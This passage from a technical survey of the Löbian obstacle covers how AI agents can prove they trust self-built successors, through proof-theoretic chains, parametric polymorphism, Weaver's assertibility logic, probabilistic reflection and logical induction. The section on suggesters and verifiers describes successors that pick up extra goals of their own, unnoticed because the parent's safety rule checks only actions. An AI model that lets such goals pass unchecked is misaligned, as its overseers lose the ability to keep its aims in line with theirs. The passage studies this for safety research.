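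Fallenstein agreed that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. She doubted that this alone would remove the problem, because Löb's theorem is one of a family of results that limit what a system can establish about itself. Turing's halting result is another, and similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning about probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle in its original form doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025), but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

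## Logics that keep trust from running down, and their costs, 2012 to 2024

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft describes two ways for an agent to approve an equally strong successor, which can approve another, without end. Herreshoff found one and Benja Fallenstein found the other. In both, the agent trusts its successor only under a condition. The agent's makers can see that the condition will never prevent this trust, but the agent can't prove it, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule the trust out. Other logicians have since proposed different solutions. All of these logics lack something one would expect a sensible reasoner to have.

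### Four requirements

The draft sets four requirements for an agent's reasoning. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) turned three of them into puzzles about a machine that may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A.

- Indefinite tiling: the chain of approved successors never has to end, and their theories never fall below some fixed strength.
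- Naturalistic trust: the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant signals that it has proved A. The machine should be able to act on the signal. By Löb's theorem it can't, and must go through the assistant's proof line by line, although it knows perfectly well how the check will turn out.
- Reflective trust: the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. It should be able to act without writing out the long proof.
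- Coherent quantified belief: the machine has proved that, for every number n, it can prove A(n). It should be able to conclude that A(n) holds for every n.

If the machine proves "A is provable," programmers could let it do anything it would be allowed to do if it had proved A. Weaver points out that this handles naturalistic and reflective trust but not the quantified case. It also fails if the machine can prove "either A is true or A is provable" but can't prove either half.

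Ignoring the word "provable" wherever it occurs would be worse. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves that 0 = 1. Dropping the references to proof turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver also shows that no consistent theory containing PA can have coherent quantified belief about its own proofs. Let A(g) be the statement "the number g does not code a proof in this theory that 0 = 1". The theory can show that A(g) is provable for every g, because a finite calculation proves A(g) if g does not code such a proof, and if g does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then conclude that A(g) is true for every g, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. A theory can still reason this way about the proofs of a different theory, such as the one its successor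 uses.

### Why an endless chain of trust collapses

That suggests giving every agent a different theory. Let T₀ consist of PA and the soundness schema for T₁, let T₁ consist of PA and the soundness schema for T₂, and so on forever. One program can list the axioms of all these theories, so each can refer to the next. We say that a theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema. No theory has an axiom that makes it trust itself, and the chain has no weakest member at which trust would run out.

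Unfortunately, every theory in the chain is inconsistent. Let E be the statement "from some level onwards, every theory in the chain is consistent".

1. T₀ proves E. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, and accepts whatever the next one proves. T₁ can therefore prove that T₂ is consistent, that T₃ is consistent, and so on for every later level. PA can verify this general fact about T₁, and T₀ trusts T₁, so T₀ concludes that all the later theories are consistent. Every other theory in the chain proves E in the same way.
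2. Now add E to PA. The theory PA + E proves that some theory T_k in the chain is consistent. But T_k contains PA and proves E, so if T_k is consistent, PA + E must be consistent too. PA + E has thus proved its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. PA + E is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves E false.
4. T₀ contains PA, so it proves both E and its negation.

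### Herreshoff's chain

The collapse depends on PA being able to verify, for all levels at once, that each theory trusts the next. Herreshoff prevented this by making the trust conditional. For each formula φ, his T_n has the axiom

ψ(n) → (if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ)

where ψ(n) is the statement "the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", the much stronger set theory.

To check ψ(500), a computer decodes the number 500 and checks that the result is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, every number passes this check. T₅₀₀ then proves ψ(500) by calculation and so trusts T₅₀₁. But PA can't prove that every number passes, because that would prove ZF consistent. Since ZF proves everything that PA proves, ZF would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So each theory trusts the next,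 but none of them can prove that this continues forever.

The condition has to concern a theory stronger than PA. If ψ(n) were about contradictions in PA, PA could prove by Weaver's two-case argument that every ψ(n) is provable. PA could then verify the trust at all levels, and the chain would collapse as before.

To prove that Herreshoff's chain is consistent, suppose that T₀ proves a contradiction. The proof must use at least one false axiom, and since the axioms of PA are true, that axiom is a trust axiom. A trust axiom in T₀ is false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves some false φ. The proof of φ must also use a false axiom, so ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves something false, and so on up the chain. So ψ(n) is true for every n, and ZF is consistent.

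A modest extension of PA that can express which arithmetical sentences are true can carry out this argument. If T₀ proved a contradiction, the extension could confirm this by calculation and would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF can prove everything about numbers that the extension can, so ZF would again prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too.

The repair has the strange side effect that every theory in the chain, starting with T₀, proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we added the statement "ZF is consistent" to every theory, they could all prove that the condition never fails, and the chain would turn back into the inconsistent one. When adding a statement makes a theory inconsistent, the theory already proves that the statement is false.

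An agent that uses T₀ believes that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, although it can check any particular number and find that it doesn't. Suppose the agent can set the registers only by running a program that first searches for a contradiction in ZF, and that a heavy penalty applies if the program never finishes. The agent would start the program because it can prove that the search will end.

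A cleverer condition would not remove the problem. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. This means that a theory's axioms can't all be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but only of structures that also contain extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In a model of Herreshoff's T₀, one of the extra numbers serves as the contradictory proof.

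For a series that a program can list, the reason is much the same as before. The statement "each theory in the series trusts the next" is true. If we add it to every theory, the theories can verify the trust at all levels, which makes them inconsistent. The original theories must therefore be able to disprove the statement, even though it is true.

### The procrastination paradox

A simple example shows that a chain of trust can also make an agent fail at an ordinary task. This may matter to more agents than the false theorem about ZF, since few need to know whether ZF is consistent.

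An agent wants a button to be pressed and has no preference about when. Each day it can press the button or leave the task to a successor of the same design that uses the next theory in the chain. It may leave the task only if it has a proof that the button will eventually be pressed, and it always leaves the task when it finds such a proof. Otherwise, it presses the button.

On day 0, the agent considers waiting. Its successor will either press the button or wait, and will wait only if it has proved in T₁ that the button will be pressed. Because the agent trusts T₁, it can prove that the button will be pressed in either case, so it waits. On day 1, the successor reasons in the same way about its own successor, which uses T₂. This continues every day, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each one follows its rule correctly.

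No single handover causes the failure, since an agent could safely have left the task until tomorrow if tomorrow's agent had pressed the button. A researcher who comments as jessicata called it a problem of "infinite buck-passing". Designers want an endless series of agents that trust each other, but the agents in such a series prove that the button will be pressed, and none of them presses it. The old descending chain, from PA+2 to PA+1 to PA, doesn't have this fault. If the design allows no theory weaker than PA, the last agent has no successor it can trust, so it presses the button itself.

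The paradox affects goals that require something to happen eventually, because no finite wait shows that such a goal has failed. A deadline removes the problem. If somebody must press the button by day 10, all the earlier agents may wait, but the agent on day 10 can see that waiting longer would miss the deadline.

Goals that require something never to happen are also safe, even if the agent's theory is unsound, as long as it is consistent. Suppose a theory that contains PA proves that a program never enters wrong numbers, but the program enters some at step 40. PA can prove that this happens by tracing the program's first 40 steps, so the theory contradicts itself. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore can't prove a false claim of this kind, so Herreshoff's chain is reliable for goals such as never damaging the registers.

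An agent with such a goal therefore only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein (2013) describes a construction of this kind in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, which came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop. The theories can all be sound because each proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound.

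Another possible solution is for agents to care less about later times. Jessicata thought one could probably prove that agents behave optimally if their utility function is continuous, as it is when they discount the future. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ. Pressing it today is worth 1, pressing it on day 100 is worth less than 0.00003, and never pressing it is worth 0, so a promise to press it eventually is worth almost nothing.

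She wasn't sure people would want such a utility function. It implies that a wonderful human civilisation that dies out after enough years is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

Some approaches that don't rely on ordinary proofs have the same weakness. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an online discussion, covers two candidate solutions to the tiling problem, Christiano's probabilistic logic and reflective oracles. Reflective oracles are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult them. Both approaches fail the button test in this form.

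### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

The other construction in the draft uses a single theory for every agent and avoids false theorems. Fallenstein added a new symbol, κ (kappa), to the language of PA. It stands for some whole number, but no axiom states which one. The new theory, T_κ, has this axiom for each formula φ:

κ > 0 → (if T_κ proves φ, then φ[κ − 1])

Here φ[κ − 1] is the formula φ with κ replaced by κ − 1. For example, if T_κ proves "the reactor will be safe for κ steps", and κ is greater than 0, then the reactor will be safe for κ − 1 steps.

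If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom is the soundness statement for φ with the condition κ > 0 in front. T_κ can't remove the condition, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive φ from the axiom.

Induction on κ shows that the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers whatever value κ has. When κ = 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose the axioms are true when κ = n. Then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ = n. So if T_κ proves φ, then φ[κ − 1] is true when κ = n + 1, which is what the new axioms require. The axioms are therefore true for every value of κ, so T_κ proves nothing false about ordinary numbers.

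An agent using the theory acts only when it has proved in T_κ that the world will be safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it wants to spend one step building a successor that follows the same rule, and it can see that the building itself does no harm. There are two cases.

If κ is 0, the agent has no steps to prove safe, so the requirement is trivially met. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only after proving in T_κ that the world will be safe for κ steps from then on. The new axiom lets the parent conclude that the world will be safe for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the step spent building the successor gives the κ safe steps the parent needed to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

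The agents can prove only that the world will be safe for κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number. Their makers know that the theorems of T_κ are true for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the world will be safe forever.

An agent of this kind doesn't procrastinate. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press the button no later than κ steps from now. If κ is 0, somebody must press it immediately, so the agent can't prove that waiting is acceptable, and it presses the button. But it must press now even if waiting a day would be wiser. The makers could allow a delay by giving the agent the goal of never letting a fixed day, such as day 10, pass with the button unpressed.

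The goal must also divide into separate requirements for each step, as "nothing explodes" does. A goal such as "finish this eventually, but take your time before you choose a deadline" doesn't divide so easily. Fallenstein worked on more flexible versions that use infinite ordinals and would let the agent choose a finite deadline later.

It is also hard to say what an agent that reasons in T_κ believes. The agent can't rule out that its successor's reasoning will fail after κ steps, but accepts the successor anyway because its goal doesn't concern anything later. People who trust their future selves don't seem to have such a number in mind. Still, the agent behaves sensibly, and its theory has no false theorems about numbers, so this seems to be the better of the draft's two constructions for safety goals.

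### Suggesters, verifiers and extra goals

An agent has to find its proofs as well as trust them. Fallenstein and Soares described a design with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that the action meets the agent's standard, such as safety for κ steps. The verifier checks the proof and carries out the action if the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid or doesn't arrive in time, the verifier takes a default action known to be harmless.

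Like the proposer in Amin's scheme, the suggester can be anything, even a genetic algorithm, because the verifier will reject any bad proof. This fits the Vingean principle well, since a parent considering a successor can ignore the successor's suggester and study only the verifier, which is a much smaller program.

The design doesn't avoid the Löbian obstacle, so the verifier needs a theory such as T_κ. It also doesn't ensure that a successor has only its parent's goals. For example, the agent described earlier must enter two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, or else leave the registers empty. Suppose a suggester proposes a successor that follows this rule but also requires the first number to be smaller than the second. The successor would enter 2 and 6 but not 6 and 2. The verifier accepts it because everything it does satisfies the parent's rule. The parent has no reason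 to notice the extra goal, since its rule covers only the successor's actions.

Extra goals can build up over many generations. The new successor will judge its own successor by the stricter rule, so the preference for a smaller first number is likely to last. The next successor might also require the first number to be odd. If no pair then meets all the requirements, the agent leaves the registers empty forever. Each handover was acceptable under the rule in force at the time, because empty registers do no harm.

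Extra goals might also be dangerous in a realistic setting, where no safety rule covers everything people care about. A successor could pursue a goal of its own in any way the rule allows. A parent could notice this only by comparing how well different successors serve the parent's goal, and a rule that only separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones doesn't require that comparison.

### A version in a proof assistant

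In 2015, Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented part of this work in HOL4, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs that help people write formal proofs and accept a theorem only when every step follows the rules. HOL4's logic, HOL (higher-order logic), is much richer than PA, and engineers use it to verify real software.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the step from "HOL proves φ" to φ. HOL can't justify this step for all of its own theorems, so they assumed that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so large that HOL can't prove there is one. This assumption let them construct a model of HOL inside HOL in which everything that HOL proves is true. But φ might mean something different inside the model than outside it, so their software produces a proof, for a given φ, that the two meanings agree.

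A single large cardinal lets an agent trust proofs that don't use the large cardinal, much as an agent using PA+1 can trust proofs in PA. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and extended the method to "model polymorphism", which is related to parametric polymorphism and is meant for systems that replace themselves. They mechanised a form of reasoning that a self-replacing program would need and showed that it works in a logic strong enough for practical verification. Somebody would still have to write the agent, describe its surroundings in HOL, and find the proofs.

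### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, replaced "true" with a weaker notion, "assertible", instead of putting a condition on the step from "provable" to "true". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. That justification can be any perfectly good argument and need not be a proof in a particular formal theory.

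Weaver starts with a theory of arithmetic that contains PA and adds axioms about assertibility. One, called capture, states that if A holds, then A is assertible. Others state that "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are, and that "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n. Another states that if A and "if A then B" are both assertible, then so is B. The last axiom states that all the theory's other axioms are assertible.

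The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. The axioms are assertible, and every step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence, so the last line is assertible too. The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the theory has no axiom stating that if A is assertible, then A.

Weaver deliberately left that axiom out. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, which is a contradiction, so L is false. With the axiom "if L is assertible, then L", L would therefore not be assertible. But that is what L states, so L would also be true.

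For statements about assertibility, he also had to give up the law that every statement is either true or false, because with that law the theory could prove that a contradiction is assertible. He therefore used intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume the law in general.

Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits the machine to take some action, so does "A is assertible". When the machine learns that its assistant has proved A, it can conclude that A is assertible and act. If it proves that A(n) is provable for every n, it can conclude that "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible and act. The rule also works when the machine knows only that A is true or provable, since A is assertible in both cases.

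The machine never concludes that A is true. Its makers need some reason to think that the rule will not let it act on falsehoods. Weaver provides one by proving that if the axioms of the original arithmetic are true, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

Consistency alone is not enough. If the makers add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, the enlarged theory is consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the machine may then do anything that 0 = 1 would permit.

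#### Letting the assistant act

So far the assistant has only proved theorems. A parent that lets a successor act has to endorse every action the successor might take, and Weaver found this much harder. The simplest remedy is to keep the successor as an assistant that is not allowed to act. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

His other solution uses an infinite list of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 more than the next. The first agent acts only when it can prove that its action will make "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means it is assertible that the sentence is assertible. The second agent has the same rule with κ₂, and so on.

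Suppose the first agent can prove that the second will take some action. It knows that the second will first prove that this action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, which adds a layer and brings the total to κ₂ + 1, which equals κ₁. The first agent may therefore start the second, and the second may start a third in the same way, with all of them using the same theory.

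Ordinary whole numbers cannot fill this list, because a list of them that falls by 1 each time must end. The axioms are still consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of the constants, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He doubted that the delegation problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it, had any solution without this strangeness.

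Weaver's argument for delegation works for any goal, including the goal that somebody eventually presses a button. The second agent may satisfy the first by starting a third, so these agents appear vulnerable to the procrastination paradox.

Against the draft's four requirements, the constructions compare as follows.

| Construction | Indefinite tiling | Naturalistic trust | Reflective trust | Coherent quantified belief |
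|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's chain | Yes, but all the theories are unsound | Only in agents at later levels | Only for proofs at later levels | Only for proofs at later levels |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals that divide into steps | If κ > 0 | If κ > 0 | If κ > 0 |
| Weaver's logic | Yes, with the constants κ₁, κ₂ and so on | Enough to act on, not to believe | Enough to act on, not to believe | Enough to act on, not to believe |

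### Logics of belief without introspection

Löb's theorem also causes problems for the formal logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers and game theorists use. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examines what happens when the agents in these logics can consider sentences about their own beliefs, such as "I do not believe this sentence".

The proof of Löb's theorem works for belief as well as for provability if the agent has three abilities in addition to this one. If it believes A and believes "if A then B", it believes B. It believes every theorem of the logic. And it has positive introspection, meaning that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. In the most common logic of belief, the agent has all three abilities and also never believes a contradiction.

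These assumptions can't all hold. Since the agent never believes a contradiction, "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true" holds trivially. This statement is a theorem of the logic, so the agent believes it and, by Löb's theorem, also believes the contradiction. The standard logic of knowledge has a similar problem. It assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, which by Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything.

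Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection. He proposes two logics in which an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In one, an agent believes A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A. The other is weaker and requires only that its knowledge not rule this out. He argues that real people are like this, because they don't always know whether they know something. An alternative would be to keep introspection and allow an agent to "know" false things, but he thinks this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

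Dropping introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge is still vulnerable to the old paradox of the knower, which doesn't use introspection. The paradox uses two assumptions that both of Ahrenbach's logics keep: whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, the sentence would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know the sentence, which is what the sentence states, so it is true. We have now proved the sentence within the logic, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction.

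This argument doesn't apply to the logic of belief, because beliefs can be false. Ahrenbach doesn't discuss whether an agent that reasons this way could approve a successor. An agent that acts on formal proofs would find it hard to adopt the remedy anyway, because when it has proved something, it can prove by a simple calculation that it did.

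## Trust in one's own future probabilities, 2013 to 2022

People rely on an accountant because they expect nearly all the figures to be right, even without a proof that every one will be. A reasoner that holds its conclusions with some probability might be able to trust a successor in the same way. Although Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving that everything it proves is true, it doesn't obviously prevent a reasoner from expecting that about 90% of the sentences it will one day believe with 90% confidence will be true.

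Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, took a first step in this direction with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in the paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

Tarski showed that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can't contain a word for its own truth. If it did, someone could write a sentence meaning "I am not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't. One standard remedy is to discuss each language in a richer one, which leads to a tower of languages much like the theories PA, PA+1 and beyond. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors objected that this second remedy sets no limit on how many sentences end up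 undefined, and that people want to reason about many of them. They gave every sentence a probability instead.

### The sentence "you assign me less than 30%"

Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence φ. The reasoner's language contains a symbol for P, so the reasoner can express claims about its own probabilities, such as "P('φ') is less than 0.3". The quotation marks around φ show that the claim is about the sentence φ, coded as a number.

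The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that P(φ) behaves like the chance that φ holds in a complete and consistent description of mathematics drawn at random. Contradictions therefore get probability 0, and theorems of the reasoner's theory get probability 1.

The reasoner should also know its own probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors expressed this as a reflection principle, which covers every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

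if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

For example, if the reasoner gives φ a probability of 90%, it is certain that this probability lies between 89% and 91%, and even between 89.999% and 90.001%, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 90%.

Let G be the sentence "you assign me a probability less than 30%". If the reasoner gives G a probability of 50%, the reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 40% and 60%. It is therefore certain that G is false, and should have given G 0%. If it gives G 20%, it is certain that this probability is below 25%. It is therefore certain that G is true, and should have given G 100%. The same argument rules out every probability except 30%.

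The contradiction disappears if the reasoner's probability for G is exactly 30%. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 29.999% and 30.001%, but the principle leaves open whether it is below 30%. The reasoner gives a 30% chance to its being just below 30%, which would make G true, and a 70% chance to its being 30% or just above.

The principle would fail if the intervals included their endpoints. The reasoner would then know that its probability for G was at least 30% and at most 30%. It would therefore be certain that G was false, and the contradiction would return.

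This escape leaves the reasoner with a very small error about itself. Let H be the sentence "you assign me a probability less than 100%". By the same reasoning, the reasoner gives H exactly 100%. It is therefore certain that its probability for H is less than 100%, which is false. But it is also certain that the shortfall is smaller than a billionth, or any other positive fraction one can name. The models of its theory contain infinitesimal numbers that can represent this shortfall, much as the models of Herreshoff's T₀ contain extra whole numbers.

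### What the fixed-point argument delivers

Satisfying the principle for one paradoxical sentence is easy, but the reasoner has to satisfy it for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, an online guide to the paper, outlines the proof that this is possible.

Each coherent set of probabilities, P, can be matched with the collection of all coherent sets that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P('φ') lies between a and b". If P belongs to its own collection, it satisfies the reflection principle, because it assigns probability 1 to these true statements about itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that such a P exists.

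A graph for the sentence G shows why. The horizontal axis is the probability that P actually gives to G, and the vertical axis is the probability that a correct describer of P may give to G. Left of 30%, the describer is certain that G is true, so the graph runs along the top at 100%. Right of 30%, the describer is certain that G is false, so the graph runs along the bottom at 0%. At exactly 30%, the describer can't tell which side the figure is on and may give G any probability, so a vertical line joins the two pieces. The diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, has to cross the graph somewhere, and it crosses the vertical line at a height of 30%.

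The theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist, but no program can calculate them. If a program could compute P to any accuracy, it could go through all sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation to a list, choosing one whose probability, given the list so far, is above a third. The list's probability would always be above zero, so the list would never contradict the reasoner's theory, and it would settle every question in arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

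The reasoner also can't know that it satisfies the reflection principle. Suppose it were certain that its probabilities were coherent and satisfied the principle for every sentence. It could then reason, "If my probability for H is below 100%, I am certain that it is below 100%. But H is the statement that it is below 100%, so I am certain of H, and my probability for it is 100%." It would conclude that its probability for H is 100%, and so that H is false. Its actual probability for H would therefore be 0%. By the reflection principle, it would also be certain that this probability was below 50%, which contradicts its conclusion that the probability is 100%.

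*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an online post that grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein, proves that the reasoner cannot give the principle even a small positive probability. This ruled out a more modest hope, that the reasoner could start with a small probability and gain insight into itself by repeatedly assuming that the principle was true. In the comments, readers discussed a weaker principle that tolerates a fixed error. One recalled that Christiano had a proof against that too, at least for small errors, but couldn't remember the details.

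Even a computable version would not have given a parent a reason to trust a successor, because the reflection principle concerns an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities, not their accuracy. A weather forecaster can know that she has announced a 90% chance of rain without knowing whether it rains on nine out of ten of the days when she does so. The principle also doesn't cover later times or actions, and agents that used this logic to decide when to leave a task to a successor ran into the procrastination paradox.

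### What researchers asked of a solution in 2015

By January 2015, when MIRI released Fallenstein and Soares's report *Vingean Reflection*, the researchers expected to move to probabilistic reasoning eventually but still worked mostly on proofs. They hoped the lessons would apply to more realistic agents.

In MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to be able to observe that a smarter successor reasons much as it does, recall that its own reasoning is sound, and conclude that the successor's is sound too. The agent should reach very high confidence this way without running into paradoxes of self-reference. They expected that an agent might do most of its thinking with probabilities and reserve something like formal verification for dangerous changes to itself, as engineers use formal verification for autopilot software.

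They warned that many of Gödel's obstacles carry over straightforwardly to the early probabilistic logics. They also pointed out that standard probability theory, like standard decision theory, assumes a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

That assumption is unreasonable for long computations. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so by the usual laws of probability anyone who is sure of the axioms should be equally sure of φ. But most people have never worked out the digit, and would sensibly give φ a probability of about 10%. A parent that has read its successor's code is in a similar position, because it hasn't worked out everything the code will do.

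### Prices on mathematical sentences

The most successful theory of this kind of uncertainty came from MIRI, in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016). It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 40% on some day, it must buy or sell shares in φ at 40 cents that day.

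Suppose a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of another sentence, ψ, costs 30 cents. A trader who buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents. If φ is true and ψ is false, the shares of φ pay $3, and the trader makes $2.40. If φ is false and ψ is true, the trader owes $2 on the shares of ψ and loses $2.60 altogether.

Meanwhile, a slow program proves and publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. A trader exploits the market if, across the outcomes that the published theorems have not yet ruled out, its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to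 choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Traders who spot a pattern before the theorem prover does can profit from it unless the prices already reflect it. If a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 30 cents, a trader could sell one every day and make about 20 cents on each, on average. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted quickly. Similarly, if one sentence follows from another by a pattern that a trader can recognise, its shares can't stay cheaper than the other's for long.

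Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Each day, it simulates a growing list of traders, combines them into one, and looks for prices at which this combined trader would hardly trade. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates the theorem for any program that publishes theorems, and notes that the exact limit on the traders' running time is not crucial.

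The search for prices has its own version of the sentence G. Let χ be the sentence "my price today is less than 50 cents". If χ costs less than 50 cents, it is true, and traders can make a lot of money by buying it. If it costs 50 cents or more, it is false, and they can do the same by selling it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. The rules therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see the price only to a limited precision, which serves the same purpose as the open intervals in the reflection principle.

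#### Learning to trust a theory

A logical inductor based on PA can't prove that PA is consistent, but it learns to expect that nobody will find a contradiction. For any computable length limit, such as 10ⁿ symbols on day n, its probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction within the limit approaches 100% as n grows. It learns to trust stronger theories in the same way, such as ZFC (ZF with one more axiom), provided they are consistent. By contrast, a parent that reasons by proofs in PA can't even trust a successor that uses PA.

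A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody proved otherwise could do this too. But if traders have an efficient way to list inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also promptly learns to distrust those theories, even when their shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found.

A logical inductor based on PA remains undecided about the general question. Its probability for "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0% and 100%, because PA can neither prove nor disprove it. Similarly, on day n, once n is large enough, the inductor will be nearly certain that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0, but it never becomes certain that all Goodstein sequences do. An agent that has to set two registers or run one program may need only trust in the particular cases.

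### The self-trust theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. Let Pₙ(φ) be its probability for φ on day n, and let m be a later day that depends on n by some simple rule, such as m = 2ⁿ. For each n, let φₙ be a sentence that an efficient program can write down. Then for any probability p,

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)]

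Eₙ is the average value that the reasoner expects on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a blurred test of whether the later probability is above p. It equals 0 up to p, rises steadily to 1 over a small interval above p, and stays at 1. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". When p is 90%, the formula means that, of the sentences the reasoner will later give a probability above 90%, it already expects at least about 90% to be true.

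Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 40% chance that it will later assign φ a probability above 90%. If we ignore the blur, the theorem implies that it must now assign a probability of at least about 0.9 × 40% = 36% to both this happening and φ being true.

To see why, suppose the reasoner priced the combined claim at only 20 cents. A trader could buy one share in it and sell nine-tenths of a share in "the later price of φ will be above 90 cents" for 0.9 × 40 = 36 cents, leaving the trader 16 cents ahead. If the later price of φ is not above 90 cents, neither share pays anything, and the trader keeps the 16 cents. If it is above 90 cents, the trader owes 90 cents but can sell the first share for at least that much, because its payout now depends only on whether φ is true, so the trader still makes at least 16 cents. If the reasoner kept making such mistakes, the trader's winnings would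 grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them.

A related theorem implies that the reasoner can't expect its probability to move in a particular direction. If it gives φ 60% today and thinks it will later give φ either 90% or 30%, it must consider the two about equally likely. If it thought 90% was more likely, its probability today should already be above 60%.

The self-trust theorem avoids the Löbian obstacle because it is weaker than the soundness schema. It guarantees only that the reasoner will be right about as often as it expects, and it doesn't apply exactly at the probability threshold. The sentence "on day m you will give me less than 90%" is certainly false if its probability on day m is above 90%, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. That probability will be extremely close to 90%, where the blurred test gives almost no weight, so both sides of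 the inequality are near zero.

### From later beliefs to a redesigned successor

The theorem's guarantee holds only in the long run, which is an important weakness for anyone who must decide on a particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if you replaced its prices for the first billion days with random numbers, because no trader can win an unlimited amount from a billion days of bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how quickly the good properties appear.

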